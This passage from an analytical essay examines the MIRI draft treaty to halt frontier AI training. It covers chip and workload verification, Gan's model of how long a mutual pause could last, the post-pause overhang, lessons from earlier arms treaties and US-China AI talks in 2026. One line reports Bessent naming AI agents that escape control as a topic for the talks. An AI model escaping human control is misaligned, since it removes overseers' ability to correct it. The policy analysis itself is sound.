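|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | How many chips exist and who has them | Sales records and export licences, but no international register |
| Site inspection | Whether chips are where their owners say they are | Outside evaluators at some companies, but no foreign inspectors |
| Intelligence | Hidden sites and secret recruitment | National spy agencies |
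| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and forbidden research | Legal protection in some places, but no international channel |
| Checks on workloads | Whether chips are training a model or serving users | Mostly research and prototypes |

New chips are the easiest to count, since few factories make them. Barnett notes that most existing computing power is in relatively few large data centres. But inspectors could find nearly all the chips and still miss enough for a dangerous training run. The chips already smuggled into China may be enough for several such runs.

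Inspectors would also have to work quickly. If a country secretly diverted 10,000 H100s just after it updated its register, those chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations before the next update, 30 times the limit. The draft therefore provides for continuous monitoring at declared sites and short-notice inspections elsewhere. But countries may refuse to open military data centres, and would then have trouble proving that they were hiding nothing there, even if that were true.

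Inspections can also create the insecurity they are meant to reduce. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country's weaknesses. An inspector who learns a data centre's layout also learns how to attack it. The draft makes this worse by gathering chips at fewer sites, which are easier to disable. Scher and colleagues see that ease as an advantage.

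Research is harder to monitor than hardware because developing a new algorithm doesn't require a large building. But Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so inspectors could interview many of them. Rivals might also notice if leading researchers disappeared into a secret programme. These checks would stop working if AI systems could do the research. Whistleblowers might reveal what interviews miss, but a Chinese engineer who reported violations to a body half controlled by Washington could be prosecuted as a spy.

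Methods for checking what chips are running need the most technical development. Inspectors would need regular physical access to the chips until engineers built tamper-resistant monitors into them. If governments did not trust the monitors, Barnett writes, they could switch the chips off and let rivals confirm that the power was off. This would be convincing, but it would end the ordinary use of AI that the draft tries to preserve.

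Several weak layers of detection can add up to a strong one. If each of the five layers had an independent 30% chance of finding a secret project, the chance that at least one found it would be 83%. But the layers are not fully independent, since a closed military base, smuggled chips and a loyal staff could hide a project from most of them at once.

### How long would the other side have to respond?

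Detecting a violation helps only if there is still time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that pause AI development and watch each other for cheating. One country starts six months ahead of the other.

The follower makes progress through its own research, at a speed a, and by learning from the leader. In each month it closes a fraction δ of the gap G between them, so its total speed is a + δG. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy as it catches up, and so slows down. The time it needs is

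ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG/a

Here u compares what the follower learns from the leader with what it finds out for itself. If the follower kept pace with the leader before the halt, the catch-up time is longer than the original lead by a factor of

(1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

If four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from the leader, u is 4, the factor is about two, and a leader six months ahead can halt for 12 months before losing its position. If half of the progress comes from the leader, it can halt for a little over eight months, and if none does, it can halt for only six. Gan's main case uses 12 months, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project. Gan worked backwards from it to conclude that the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader, but nobody has measured the real share.

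When both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but the time available to respond to cheating shrinks. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. A follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs only 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs only 5.7.

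Whether the agreement survives depends on what each government would gain by cheating and how much it would pay to stop the other from doing so. Let C be a country's payoff when both comply, B its payoff from cheating successfully, and R its payoff in an open race. Each unit of monitoring costs k and adds one expected discovery a month. Cheating has to be a worse bet than complying, and monitoring must cost less than cooperation gains. Both are possible only if the time to respond is at least

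k ln[(B − R)/(C − R)]/(C − R)

Gan's main case sets C at 2.5, B at 3.2, R at 1 and k at 27, which gives a threshold of 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that threshold in month 18.9 of the pause. From then on, at least one government would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Response time needed | How long both would keep the agreement |
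|---|---|---|
| Main case | 6.9 months | Until month 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 5.4 months | Until month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | Until at least month 31.8 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 8.9 months | Until month 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. Gan assumes it lowers the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%. The 31.8 months in the next row come from the length of the pause, 36 months in every row. After month 31.8, a cheat could not catch up before the scheduled restart, so the model no longer applies.

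These figures depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and other choices change them a lot. In the main case, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace. The agreement lasts only eight months if the follower's own pace is 27% of the leader's, and two and a half months if it is 42%. By Gan's formula, China's own research would run at about 38% of America's pace if China used its compute, which is about a seventh of America's, as well as America does.

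A higher risk of catastrophe from racing can also weaken the threat that deters cheating. The payoffs above assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. If the chance is about 80%, as in Gan's simulation, a government that caught its rival cheating would at first rather stay paused than race too. Its threat to restart would not be believable until six months of safety research had made a race less deadly, so the agreement would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

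Deterring a rational government also takes much less monitoring than stopping a determined one. At the start of the pause in the model's main case, a 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unattractive. Even if both governments spent as much on monitoring as cooperation is worth to them, they would catch only 49% of cheating attempts in time. Scher and colleagues consider one successful breakout as dangerous as a nuclear war, so by their standard a halt would need much better monitoring than the level that satisfies both governments in the model.

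### What happens when the pause ends?

Daniel Kokotajlo's overhang objection is also based on growing compute. It holds that developers would advance much faster after a pause because chips would have improved in the meantime.

Gan's model allows an estimate of how much of the delay would disappear. As in Gan's model of competing developers, the takeoff period lasts 18 months without a pause. If both countries pause at the beginning for d months and then resume at full speed, the takeoff period lasts

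12 log₂(1 + 1.83 × 2^(−d/12)) months

| Length of pause | Takeoff period after the restart | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

A one-year pause would keep less than half its effect, while a three-year pause would keep 60%. Faster development after the restart can never recover more than the original 18 months, so each extra month of a long pause adds nearly a month of lasting delay.

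The sudden jump is a more serious problem than the lost time. After a three-year pause, developers would pass through the most dangerous stage in less than four months, so governments would have little time to notice a failure and react. Gan still finds that a mutual two-year pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7%, because safety research continues in the meantime. But that result assumes the danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff. If the other country's takeoff also finishes, the risk after the same pause is 79%.

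Compute might grow more slowly during a real halt. Companies buy chips partly to train better models, and a ban on large training runs would remove that reason, though user demand could keep growing. Governments could also limit chip production, or end the halt by raising the training limit in small steps and stopping if something went wrong. A treaty that expired on a fixed date would carry the greatest risk of a jump. The MIRI draft has no such date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years and experts agree that their methods work.

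### Three treaties and a failed plan

Earlier treaties show how much depends on whether members can detect cheating and whether they want the treaty to succeed.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has 191 parties. Most of them gave up the right to nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. A bomb needs kilograms of enriched uranium or plutonium, so inspectors can account for the material at more than 700 declared facilities. They failed to find Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 war because they mainly visited sites Iraq had declared. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced an extra agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can decline it.

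Four countries have still acquired nuclear weapons outside the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and North Korea joined but later announced its withdrawal. The treaty can succeed despite these failures, because each additional nuclear power makes the world more dangerous without ending it. A treaty against superintelligence might fail completely the first time anyone broke it.

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write it, then secretly expanded its own weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Laboratories that made vaccines could hide weapons work because much of the equipment was the same. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size only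 after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

Nine years later the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose American companies' secrets. Work on AI algorithms is similarly hard to inspect, because a small team can do it in an ordinary office. Large training runs are closer to the nuclear case, since they need scarce equipment and a lot of electricity.

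The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of the three. Its members have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls, which were destroying the ozone layer. Few companies made these chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. An American government study found that the United States would benefit from cutting them even if nobody else did. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members later paid poorer ones to switch. Scientists can also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

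| | Can others detect cheating? | Do members want to comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Usually at declared sites, less reliably elsewhere | Most do, but some want a weapon for their security |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Rarely | Most do, but each fears that others are cheating |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, from measurements of the air | Yes, once substitutes exist |
| A halt to frontier AI | Probably for large training runs, poorly for algorithms | Only if they fear the technology more than they want it |

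AI does not yet have an equivalent of DuPont's substitutes. A treaty would be much easier to keep if a safer kind of AI earned nearly as much money. The draft's exemptions for medicine and self-driving cars are a small step in that direction.

The Baruch Plan failed before any inspections began. In June 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, and that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, and it refused to give up its Security Council veto. The American plan would have required it to admit inspectors and stop its own research while the United States still had the only bombs. The Soviet Union exploded its first nuclear device in 1949.

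The MIRI draft avoids part of this problem, because both powers would stop training at the same time and both would have a veto. But the United States would still be ahead when the halt began, and preserving that lead would suit it better than China. In Gan's model, if the leader expects 55% of the control over the future in an open race instead of 50%, the follower has less to gain from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat, and the agreement lasts until month 10.8 instead of month 18.9.

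### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI regularly, but they have agreed on very little. In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Xi and Donald Trump decided that their governments would start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. China's Commerce Ministry said a first discussion took place during trade talks in September, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

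Trump and Xi formally established the dialogue in Washington later that month. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The two governments also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to talk again by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese government's account, describes the same arrangements but calls the subject artificial intelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that escape control and private groups with cyber and biological weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

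In November Bessent said the two countries were setting up the incident channel and expected to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state agency Sputnik. Shared tests could help later negotiators define which models are dangerous. They could also fit the transparency and confidence-building stage that begins MIRI's plan.

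Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Xinhua quoted Xi as saying more generally that the countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

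None of these commitments limits training, research or the number of chips. Bessent insisted that the military understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy and promised tighter chip restrictions in the same interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August, but the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments a few months earlier.

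Trump's statements on regulating AI are mixed. In September he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he didn't want to open up American AI to a country at least a year behind, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Epoch AI puts the average lead at seven months. At the Shenzhen summit he promised to block "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Afterward he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*. He may be more willing to accept a rule he negotiates with Xi than one from an international body.

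China says it wants the United Nations to have the central role. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, but neither can impose limits. A month later the United States told the Security Council that it rejected centralised control and global governance of AI, and in February 2026 it voted against the panel's membership. More than 200 prominent people have asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026.

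China supports the UN, but that does not mean it supports a halt. In July 2026 Xi urged countries to use open-source AI, and he later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group, which includes India, Brazil and Russia. Open models give poorer countries an alternative to expensive American products, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its developer has published it. A treaty would therefore require China to restrict the kind of AI it is offering to its partners, as well as its own laboratories.

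### Who would control the treaty?

Many critics of a global halt fear the powers governments would need to enforce it. Under the MIRI draft, governments would take control of valuable private property, watch researchers and decide which AI research people may do. The US government might take the property through eminent domain, the power to take property for public purposes in return for compensation. A government could use the same powers against political opponents or ordinary companies.

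Scher and colleagues accept that danger but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. To limit abuse, they propose shared control, narrow powers and openness about how officials use them. This is a good answer to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is far away would see governments gaining new powers immediately in exchange for protection against a distant threat.

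The draft's council raises a problem even for people who share the fear. The technical body could exempt training runs from the upper limit, and only the United States and China could veto an exemption. If the two governments agreed, they could approve a large project of their own while forbidding everyone else to compete. Giving more members a veto would make this harder, but would also make it harder to extend an emergency restriction beyond 30 days. Suppose each member independently has a 20% chance of supporting an abusive exemption and a 90% chance of supporting a necessary restriction. A council of two would pass the exemption 4% of the time and the restriction 81% of the time. A council of five would almost never pass the exemption, but would pass the restriction only 59% of the time.
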